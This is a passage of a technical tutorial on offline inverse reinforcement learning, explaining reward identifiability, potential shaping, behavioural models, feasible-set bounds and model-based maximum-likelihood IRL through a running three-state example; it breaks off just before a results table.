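# Offline inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward from stored trajectories and checking that it is the intended goal

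## The problem, the terms and a small example

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action or change of state. IRL assumes that the person or system being observed, called the demonstrator, acts so as to collect a large total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well on it. In offline IRL, the only evidence is a fixed log of what the demonstrator did.

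People use IRL mostly when nobody knows how to write down the reward. A reward for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but a reward for scrambling an egg is hard to write, even though plenty of people could show a robot how to do it. The largest application so far seems to be in route planning. Rawat and Rust report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that engineers at Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the routes they could recommend by 16 to 24 per cent on their measure of quality.

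### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model also includes a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t.

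The value of a state under some policy is the return one can expect from that state onwards. Write V(s) for the value under the best policy and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Bellman's equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],  V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

where s′ is the next state. For a given reward, given dynamics and γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, so there is no ambiguity in going from rewards to values. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

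The running example is a world with three states, S, M and G. The demonstrator starts in S, and the episode ends in G. In S and M, the demonstrator can choose "go" or "stay". "Go" always leads from S to M and from M to G, and "stay" leaves the demonstrator in place. Entering G gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The demonstrator's own discount factor, γ0, is 0.9.

We can find the values by working backwards from the end. In M, "go" gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while waiting one step first is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so V(M) = 1. In S, "go" gives no immediate reward but leads to M, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting one step first would reduce that to 0.81, so V(S) = 0.9.

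| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | M | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| S | stay | S | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| M | go | G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | stay | M | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

### The inverse problem, and what "offline" takes away

In the inverse problem, the analyst cannot see the reward column or anything to the right of it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem roughly as follows. Someone computed a policy from an unknown reward, given some dynamics and a discount factor. The analyst sees the policy and has to find a reward as similar as possible to the unknown one. Treatments differ on whether the analyst also knows the dynamics and the discount factor.

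In practice, nobody sees a whole policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines the offline data as a list of (state, action, next state) triples generated by one expert's policy, with no rewards included. His examples are workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians choosing treatments, and drivers in traffic. For an optimal demonstrator in the example above, the log consists of (S, go, M) and (M, go, G), repeated.

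In the offline setting, the analyst can't run new trials in the environment or put new questions to the demonstrator. The log above has no record of "stay", for example, and the analyst can't try it to find out where it leads. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a version of IRL in which an agent acts for a human in a series of tasks, and the human adds evidence about the reward by giving a new demonstration whenever the agent does something surprisingly bad. An analyst with a fixed log gets no new evidence after a mistake and may never learn of the mistake.

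### Where the problem came from

Economists worked on this problem first. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices (which product, which mode of transport) to sequences of choices whose consequences unfold over time. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice. Its practitioners estimate what people want from records of what they did, mainly to predict what they would do under a different policy.

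Computer scientists usually trace the problem to Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which posed it under its current name. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They first showed that a reward makes a given policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, and write it as a list of numbers R, one per state. Let P₁ be the table of next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's action in each state, and P the same table for some other action. The demonstrator's values are then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action comes next, so it drops out of the comparison, as a short derivation by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes plain. All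 that matters is where each action leads. The demonstrator's action is best in every state exactly when

(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds for every alternative action. If the analyst knows the dynamics and γ, the only unknown is R, and it enters linearly. That makes the problem a case for linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

The example has three unknowns, r_S, r_M and r_G, which are the rewards for arriving in S, M and G. "Go" is optimal in M when r_M ≤ 0.1 r_G, and in S when r_S ≤ 0.1 r_M + 0.09 r_G. The true reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies both conditions, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

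To deal with such degenerate answers, Ng and Russell added a preference: among the rewards that pass, choose the one with the largest gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best, summed over the states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the other two parts of the program, a cap on the size of the rewards (without it the gap could grow forever) and an optional penalty that favours rewards with many zeros. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the program's answer for the example is r_G = 1 and r_M = r_S = −1. The demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under this reward, but it includes a negative reward for lingering that the true reward doesn't have. No penalty weight recovers the true reward, because as the weight rises, r_G becomes zero at 0.19, while r_M stays negative until 0.9.

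### From reward to behaviour

The inequalities assume that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In real logs, people often do different things in what looks like the same state, and a model of strict optimality can't explain that. Every IRL method therefore needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard.

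- **Optimal.** The demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q. In the example the probability of "go" is 1 in both S and M.
- **Boltzmann-rational.** The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the ordinary optimal value from the table and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10 the demonstrator chooses "go" with probability 0.71 in S and 0.73 in M.
- **Maximum causal entropy**, or soft-optimal. The demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus at each step, α times the entropy of the policy in that state (entropy is a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread). The best policy again has an exponential form, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), but Q is now a "soft" value that includes the bonuses still to come.

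The last two models have similar formulas and are easy to confuse. With α = 0.1, the multiplier in the exponent is again 10. If G carries no bonus, because no choices remain there, the soft value of M is about 1.04 and that of S about 0.99. "Go" then has probability 0.63 in S and 0.65 in M, clearly lower than under the Boltzmann model. Entering G ends the bonuses, so a soft-optimal demonstrator has some reason to delay. An analyst who fits one model to data from the other will get wrong estimates from the log.

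The economists' model is equivalent to the soft-optimal one. Rust assumed that the demonstrator always picks the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random extra that only the demonstrator sees. If these extras follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, which arises in the statistics of extremes), the choices look random to the analyst. Kang proves the equivalence using the expression log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions. This is the most an agent can get in a state from choosing at random and collecting an entropy bonus with α = 1. It is also the expected value of the best action after each Q(s, a) receives its own Gumbel extra with unit scale and zero mean. Both models therefore have the same Bellman equation, the same policy and the same distribution over logs, so no amount of offline data can distinguish them.

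The justifications for the equations still differ. Rawat and Rust, writing from the economists' side, don't see why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. Skalse and Abate partly defend the idea by arguing that someone with limited planning ability may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because the direct route is more robust to mistakes, and that the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference. They also concede that all three standard models are too simple for people, and cite work that found measurable differences between human data and data synthesised under these assumptions.

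### Three uses for a recovered reward

How good a recovered reward has to be depends on its use. The least demanding use is to copy the demonstrator in the environment where the log was recorded. The reward then only has to lead to a policy that earns about the same return as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng (2004) took this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and aimed for performance close to the expert's, without guaranteeing that they would recover the expert's weights.

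Simply copying the logged behaviour may not require a reward. Behaviour cloning applies supervised learning to the log, with states as inputs and actions as labels, and does not assume that the actions were good. In the example, it learns the perfect rule, "go in S, go in M".

The cloned rule stops being perfect when the dynamics change. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" moves forward and "go" does nothing. The cloned rule still chooses "go" in S, so it never leaves S and its return is 0. An agent that has the true reward and knows the new dynamics can plan again, choose "stay" twice and get a return of 0.9. Cloning records what the demonstrator did but not why, so it provides no reward to plan with. This is the standard argument for recovering a reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) make it fairly confidently in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they describe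 a reward as a succinct statement of preferences that remains useful when the new setting differs mildly, for instance by having extra states.

That confidence holds for the true reward but need not hold for a recovered one. Suppose we add to S an exit that ends the run and gives a reward of 0. The demonstrator would ignore the exit, since going on to G is worth 0.9. The linear program's answer from above gives a reward of −1 for arriving in S or M, so an agent with that recovered reward would value the walk to G at −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 and take the exit instead. Yet both rewards explain the original log equally well. Rawat and Rust similarly warn that a self-driving car whose designers failed to separate drivers' preferences from the dynamics of city traffic may do well in the city and fail on country roads, much as a cloned policy would. The measure of success for this second use is regret,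 the true return lost in the new environment by following the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward.

The most demanding use is to learn what the demonstrator wanted. Economists need this when they ask whether a reform would leave people better off. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone provides almost no evidence about the effects of a lower rate. In a 2022 study described by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. They estimated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would raise the welfare of most Danes, increase total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Even a correct forecast of car sales would not be enough to support the welfare claim unless the estimated preferences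 were also right.

The choice of behavioural model also matters more here. Suppose a physician sometimes departs from the usual treatment. These departures are errors under the Boltzmann model, but under Rust's they are sound decisions made for reasons that the log doesn't contain. A researcher has to choose between these explanations to infer what the physician was trying to do for the patient, but not if the aim is only to reproduce the physician's prescribing.

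## What stored behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

The linear program in the previous section found a reward that fitted the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but still led the agent out through the wrong exit. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because even an endless log is compatible with many different rewards. Most of this ambiguity comes from one operation called potential shaping.

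### Potential shaping

Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state (its "potential"), and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The additions cancel along a path. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, discounted by the same factor γ. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change it.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the new values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), and put them into Bellman's equation:

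expected value of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) ] = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The guess satisfies the equation, which has only one solution, so the guess is right. The Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action therefore stays best, and the advantages don't change. Neither do the Boltzmann probabilities, which depend only on differences between the actions' Q-values. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, V(s) is α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) instead of a maximum. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value also lowers this expression by Φ(s), so the same proof works.

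In the three-state world, let Φ be the value function: 0.9 in S, 1 in M and 0 in G. The potential of the final state has to be 0 in a world that ends, because no later step cancels it. With this shaping, "go" earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 in S and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in M, while "stay" earns 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 in S and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 in M. These are the advantages from the table in the previous section. The shaped reward gives nothing for reaching G and only penalises waiting, yet it fits the log exactly as well as the true reward does.

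### One free number per state

For a soft-optimal demonstrator with known dynamics and a known discount factor, the converse is also true: two rewards that lead to the same policy differ by shaping and by nothing else. Kang credits this to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the economists' model, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for the entropy version in 2021. To see why it holds, note that a soft-optimal policy satisfies α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Writing out Q and rearranging gives

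r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′).

Unlimited stored trajectories would determine the first term on the right-hand side. That leaves only V unknown, and V enters the equation exactly as a potential does in reward shaping. Two rewards that produce the same policy have the same first term, so they differ only by a shaping term.

With n states and m actions, there are nm rewards to find, but a policy has only n(m − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the potentials, one for each state. The example has four rewards and two observable frequencies, which leaves two free numbers, Φ(S) and Φ(M).

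Setting V to zero everywhere in the formula gives the reward r(s, a) = α log π(a | s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that this reward is always compatible with the stored trajectories. It only restates the behaviour, so it reveals nothing about a goal. But because shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, an analyst can still use this reward to calculate how much better one policy is than another without finding the true reward. They warn that this works only under the demonstrator's own discount factor and dynamics.

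The table lists four rewards that all lead a soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 0.1 to the same choices.

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped with Φ = V | Log of the policy (× α) | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 0 | 0 | −0.047 | −0.1 |
| S | stay | 0 | −0.09 | −0.099 | −0.1 |
| M | go | 1 | 0 | −0.043 | 0 |
| M | stay | 0 | −0.1 | −0.104 | −0.1 |

Someone reading the columns as statements of what the demonstrator wants would reach four different conclusions: it wants to reach G, it dislikes waiting, it likes doing what it usually does, or it receives a small penalty for every step that doesn't end the run.

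Actions with uncertain outcomes create a further ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so no amount of behaviour can distinguish the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this redistribution over next states, and state that for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators it is the only ambiguity besides shaping. It also covers transitions that never happen. "Go" never leads directly from S to G, so a reward of a million for that jump would not affect the logged behaviour and would matter only if the dynamics changed.

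None of this does any harm in the original environment, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An analyst with an endless log and the right model of a noisy demonstrator therefore recovers the right ranking. The analyst can't separate the size of the rewards from α, because a demonstrator with large rewards and a lot of noise behaves just like one with small rewards and little noise. But assuming the wrong α only rescales the recovered reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

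An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a noisy one, because the frequency of a mistake measures how bad the mistake is. Demonstrations without mistakes show only which action is best, so the advantages of "stay" could be −0.09 and −0.1, or −5 and −0.001. A reward inferred from them may therefore get the best policy right but rank the other policies wrongly, even in the original environment.

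### What narrows the set

Narrowing the possible rewards further requires knowledge from outside the log or a restriction on the reward's form. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and its payoff is part of the model's specification. If the anchor a₀ has a reward of 0, Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, as Kang presents it, recovers every other reward in three steps. In the example, "stay" can serve as the anchor. The soft-optimal demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.373 in S and 0.352 in M.

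1. **Compare the actions.** The policy gives Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = α [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)]. "Go" is better than "stay" by 0.052 in S and by 0.061 in M.
2. **Solve for V.** The anchor's Q equals V(s) + α log π(a₀ | s) by the formula for the policy, and γ × expected V(s′) by Bellman's equation, since its own reward is 0. Together these give V(s) = γ × expected V(s′) − α log π(a₀ | s), where the expectation is over the states the anchor leads to. The equation is linear and has one solution. For M it reads V(M) = 0.9 V(M) − 0.1 log 0.352, so V(M) = 1.04. In the same way, V(S) = 0.99.
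3. **Subtract the future.** The reward is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′). In M, "stay" is worth 0.94, so "go" is worth 1.00, and nothing follows it. Its reward is 1. In S, "go" is worth 0.94, all of which is the discounted value of M, so its reward is 0.

This is the true reward. If the analyst had instead declared "go" to be the action worth 0, the same three steps, applied to the same frequencies, would have returned 0, −0.09, 0 and −0.1, which is the shaped reward from above. Both rewards fit the log perfectly. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. For the same reason, an analyst can never tell from a log that the anchor was wrong.

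Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor, so that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. An analyst can therefore also require the rewards in each state to add up to zero, or estimate the average from a separate dataset that includes recorded rewards. Only the last option adds evidence. Setting the anchor to zero is easiest to defend when the anchor action is doing nothing, such as leaving a shop without buying.

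Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also narrows the set. This rules out most potentials, because shaping with them would make the reward depend on the action as well. According to Kang, a state-only reward is determined up to an added constant if and only if every non-constant potential gives a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. This means that the actions have to lead to sufficiently different next states.

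They do in the example, where a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour fits rewards of −0.1c for arriving in S or M and 1 − c for arriving in G, for any number c. Adding a constant to every step would be harmless if the run were endless. Here the run ends, so the reward for entering G has to include the constants for all the steps that never happen. Setting c = 1 gives the "cost per step" column of the table. The linear program's answer from the previous section, −1 for S and M and 1 for G, is eleven times the reward with c = 10/11, so it ranks every policy in the original world correctly. It failed at the new exit because an exit ends the run early, and the constant then affects how policies rank.

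The assumption that reward depends only on the state can also be false, for instance when actions take effort. Unlike with an anchor, the analyst can sometimes detect the error, because with enough actions some logs fit no state-only reward. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations under several dynamics also reduce the ambiguity, which matters mostly for whether a reward transfers.

### Actions and states missing from the log

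So far every probability was known exactly, but in a real log a careful demonstrator's mistakes may be too rare to estimate their probability. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the demonstrator in the example would "stay" in M about once in 22,000 visits. A log with a thousand visits would probably contain no such case, so the estimated probability would be zero and α log π would be minus infinity. The analyst could say that staying is clearly worse than going, but not that it is worse by 0.1. For the same reason, the confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues require the probability of every action to be above some positive minimum.

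If the dynamics are unknown, the analyst also can't tell where an action missing from the data would have led. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) worked out what can still be learned. They try to describe the whole feasible set, meaning all the rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Earlier definitions required the behaviour to be optimal in every state, which can't be established from a log for states the demonstrator never enters. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the demonstrator gets the highest possible return from where it starts. A state it never visits can therefore have any reward that isn't high enough to make going there the better choice.

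Even this set cannot be learned if some actions are missing from the log, however long the log grows. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound it from inside and outside, using all the dynamics that agree with the log wherever it has data. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under all of these dynamics, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. They prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data.

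Their theory uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, but the idea also applies to the example. Suppose the log contains only "go", keep three of the rewards at their true values, and ask how large the reward for "stay" in S could be. If the analyst knew that "stay" leads back to S, the limit would be 0.09, because with any larger reward the demonstrator would do better to stay in S forever. Without that knowledge, "stay" might lead to M, as "go" does. Any positive reward would then make it the better choice, so the inner set stops at 0. "Stay" might also lead straight to G and end the run. A reward of up to 0.9 would then be compatible with never choosing it, so the outer set stops at 0.9. Because this world is deterministic, a single recorded "stay" in S would show where it leads and bring both limits to 0.09.

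The inner limit of 0 follows from a general result. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the log comes only from a deterministic demonstrator, no reward in the inner set can give an unchosen action more immediate reward than the chosen one in the same state. This is a serious limitation, because much purposeful behaviour involves passing up something pleasant now for something better later, and an analyst can never certify a reward of that kind from a log without alternatives. The analyst can always certify the reward that gives 0 for the logged actions and −1 for everything else, which amounts to an instruction to copy. Lazzati and colleagues say that this brings IRL closer to behaviour cloning. Their remedy is a second log, recorded under a more varied policy. Once the analyst knows where an unchosen action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the chosen one, the inner set includes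 rewards that favour the unchosen action in the short run.

The two algorithms in the paper, IRLO and PIRLO, take these two logs as input. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) identifies which states the demonstrator visits and what it does there, uses the second log to estimate where each recorded action leads, and computes the inner and outer sets as if the estimates were exact. These sets contain too many rewards to list, so in practice the algorithm tests candidate rewards. For each one, it computes the highest and lowest value each action could have under any dynamics compatible with the data, and compares them. The demonstrator's log only has to be long enough to include every state the demonstrator visits. The required length of the second log grows roughly as H³Z/ε², where H is the number of steps in a run, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time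 that the log covers, and ε is the permitted error.

IRLO's sets are accurate in the limit, but with limited data its inner set may contain rewards that are not feasible. PIRLO (the P stands for pessimistic) corrects this by putting a margin of error around each estimated transition probability. Its inner set keeps only rewards that pass under all dynamics within those margins, while its outer set keeps any reward that passes under at least one. With a probability the analyst chooses in advance, every reward in the inner set is then feasible, and the outer set contains every feasible reward. The exact test would be too slow, so PIRLO uses a looser one that slightly widens the gap between the two sets but preserves the guarantee. An empty inner set and an outer set containing every reward would also satisfy the guarantee, so Lazzati and colleagues also prove that the gap narrows as data accumulate.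 PIRLO has an additional data requirement that grows with H⁶, so doubling the length of a run can multiply this requirement by 64. The requirement also grows as the second log covers the demonstrator's own actions more thinly.

These amounts are worst-case upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could need less. The guarantees cover only problems with finitely many states and a demonstrator who is actually optimal. Within those limits, PIRLO can check other methods by classifying any reward they propose as certainly feasible, certainly infeasible, or undecidable from this log.

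Results that look more optimistic usually set a weaker standard for recovering the reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, fitted with a soft-optimal model. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated runs, even if the log doesn't cover every state. However, they assume that the analyst has access to the environment's dynamics, and their error measure counts each direction in the space of weights only as much as the data constrain it. It therefore ignores errors in any combination of weights that doesn't affect behaviour, however large those errors are. Their theorem also allows for a demonstrator who doesn't fit the model, but the weights then converge to the best-fitting ones, which may not describe what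 the demonstrator wanted.

### When the demonstrator is not as assumed

Suppose the log shows "go" in only half of the visits to M, and the same frequencies as before in S. With "stay" again worth 0, the anchor method now gives a reward of 0.62 for entering G and 0.32 for moving from S to M, although the true reward for that move is 0. The odd behaviour in M makes M appear less valuable, but the demonstrator still leaves S as often as before, so the method fits the choices in S by adding a false reward for moving to M.

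This log could have several explanations. The demonstrator may dawdle in M out of habit, for no purpose. Or half the visits may come from people who go at once and half from people who stay, in which case the fitted reward describes neither group. Kang's theorems assume that one policy generated all the data, but it may be impossible to tell from a pooled log of states and actions that there were two.

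The log may also omit something the demonstrator could see. For example, a door between M and G may be locked half the time, and the demonstrator, who learns whether it is locked only on reaching M, stays there when it is. In Rust's model, as van der Laan and colleagues describe it, the hidden extras are independent across actions and periods. A lock that stays shut for days violates this assumption, as does a patient's allergy that a physician knows about but the record omits. The locked door also means that the analyst is wrong about which options were available. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can in some cases be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

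Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the data can't determine both the reward and the behavioural model, including how rational the demonstrator is, without further assumptions. In the example, a demonstrator who always picks the best action and gets 1 for entering G behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst action and loses 1 for entering G. Both behave like someone who wants nothing and presses "go" out of habit. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler combinations of reward and behavioural model always admits degenerate solutions like these. The theorem concerns a learner with a single stream of behaviour and no other assumptions, so it doesn't rule out learning the behavioural model separately, say from tasks where the reward is known. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate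 steps in 2019 and reported significant practical difficulties.

The analyst must therefore use one of the simplified behavioural models, and how much its errors matter depends on whether one considers the worst case or a typical one. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate ignore differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale, and measure the distance between two rewards from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are exactly reversed. They prove that for any behavioural model in which policies change continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, there are pairs of rewards nearly 1 apart whose policies are arbitrarily close. A tiny error in the model or the estimated policy can then lead the analyst to infer a reward that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to the true one.

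Such pairs are easy to construct. Suppose entering G is worth 0.001 to one Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and −0.001 to another, with β = 10 for both. Their goals are opposite, yet the first chooses "go" in M with probability 0.5003 and the second with probability 0.4975. Telling them apart would take roughly a hundred thousand visits, and even a very small error in the behavioural model would obscure the difference. However, both demonstrators are nearly indifferent to whether they enter G. The theorem is a worst-case result over all pairs of rewards and does not estimate how often an analyst would meet a bad pair.

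Confusing the models, which the previous section warned about, is a milder case. If an analyst interprets the soft-optimal demonstrator's frequencies (α = 0.1) with the Boltzmann model (β = 10), again with "stay" worth 0, the estimates are 0.61 for entering G and −0.03 for moving from S to M. The first number is far from 1, but most of that error is in the scale, and the recovered goal is still to reach G. Skalse and Abate show that a noisy model tolerates an error if and only if, for every reward the demonstrator might have, the demonstrator behaves just as the model would predict for some nearby reward. A slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics can violate this condition badly.

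The experimental evidence that Skalse and Abate cite is less discouraging than their theorem, though it doesn't contradict it. In 2021 Chan and colleagues tested IRL with a range of behavioural models taken from psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards under consideration might exclude the worst pairs. The analyst would then need to be confident that the true reward is among those that remain, and behaviour alone can't justify that confidence.

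## Fitting a reward with a learned model of the environment

The anchor method in the previous section solved for each reward directly from exact choice frequencies and known dynamics. A robot's log contains neither, because its states are lists of joint angles and speeds, hardly any state occurs twice, and nobody has a table of where each action leads. Analysts therefore usually write the reward as a function with adjustable weights, learn a simulator from the data, and fit the weights to make the demonstrator's logged choices as probable as possible.

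### The likelihood gradient

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a), where f lists the features and θ their weights. A soft-optimal demonstrator satisfies α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Write out Q and add up along a run, discounting later steps:

α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ × expected V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ].

On average over many runs, the expected V at one step cancels the −V at the next, and only the value of the starting state remains. The discounted log-likelihood L therefore satisfies

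αL(θ) = (the demonstrator's expected return under θ) − V(s₀).

The gradient of the return is the demonstrator's discounted feature totals, μ_D. V(s₀) is the return plus entropy bonuses of the best policy under θ. A small change in θ affects it through the rewards and also through the policy, but the second effect is zero to first order, because the policy is already the best one. The gradient of V(s₀) is therefore the feature totals of that policy, μ_θ, and

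gradient of αL = μ_D − μ_θ.

If the demonstrator enters G more often than the current policy does, the weight on entering G goes up. The fitting stops when the totals match.

In the three-state example, the reward has two features, "moves from S to M" and "enters G", with true weights 0 and 1. "Stay" has neither feature, so its reward is 0. The demonstrator is soft-optimal with α = 0.1, and the fit starts with both weights at 0.

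| | Moves from S to M | Enters G |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's total | 0.944 | 0.806 |
| Total under the current reward | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| Difference | 0.168 | 0.342 |

With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.17 and 0.34. These raise the policy's totals to 0.900 and 0.687, so the next update is smaller and gives 0.21 and 0.46. The first weight has moved away from its true value of 0 because the demonstrator also still leaves S more readily than the policy does. Later updates move this weight back toward 0. The objective is concave in the weights, so with small enough steps they converge to 0 and 1.

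We can compute μ_D from the log by averaging over the recorded runs, but μ_θ requires runs of the current policy, which the log doesn't contain. With zero weights, that policy chooses "stay" with probability 0.74 in S and 0.84 in M, far more often than the demonstrator, and every update changes the policy again. Offline, the runs for each policy have to come from a learned model.

Errors in that model become errors in the reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that "stay" in S leads to M half the time. Staying looks better than it is, so fitting the same choices requires extra reward for moving. The anchor method returns 0.05 for moving from S to M instead of 0.

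### Offline maximum-likelihood IRL

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces offline ML-IRL, a method that makes the simulated agent avoid places where the learned model is unreliable. It uses two datasets, one of runs by the demonstrator and a larger one of transitions that can come from anyone.

1. **Fit the dynamics.** Train several neural networks on the transitions. Each predicts the next state as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a spread.
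2. **Set a penalty.** Give every state-action pair a penalty U(s, a), a negative number that is larger in size where the model is less certain. One version takes the largest spread that any of the networks predicts and puts a minus sign in front.
3. **Improve the policy.** Inside the learned model, train a policy to maximise r + U plus the entropy bonus. A complete solution for every reward would take too long, so the implementation runs 20 simulated episodes of MOPO, an existing method for offline reinforcement learning, and moves on.
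4. **Update the reward.** Draw one run from the demonstrator's log and one from the current policy in the model. Move the weights by the difference between the two runs' discounted reward gradients, which for a linear reward are the feature totals. Return to step 3.

The reward has to change more slowly than the policy. Otherwise the runs in step 4 come from a policy optimized for an earlier reward, and the difference is no longer the gradient.

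Replacing the true dynamics with a model also breaks the cancellation in the derivation, because the logged next states come from the real environment while the expected values come from the model. Zeng and colleagues show that the leftover term is at most proportional to the model's average error on the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits, so the transitions don't need to cover the whole environment. For finite problems, the number of transitions required grows with the number of visited pairs times the number of visited states, and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in log-likelihood. The coverage requirement is still broader than it sounds, because a truly soft-optimal demonstrator tries every action in every state it can reach.

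They also prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, up to the error in the policy step, and that for linear rewards any such point is a global optimum. In that case, if the best-fitting reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, the fitted policy is close to the demonstrator's. None of these theorems bounds the error in the reward, and none could without further normalisation, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the likelihood.

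The experiments use three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and transitions from D4RL, a public collection of logs. The "medium" set contains a million transitions from a half-trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains all the transitions a learner recorded while training to a set level of performance, and "medium-expert" adds transitions from an expert-level policy to the medium set. The demonstrations are separate 1,000-step runs by an agent trained on the true reward. Zeng and colleagues compare their method with behaviour cloning, with ValueDICE (which imitates the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions without fitting a reward), and with the conservative IRL method from *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The table gives average true returns with five demonstrations. Where it gives three numbers, they are for medium, medium-replay and medium-expert transitions,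 in that order.

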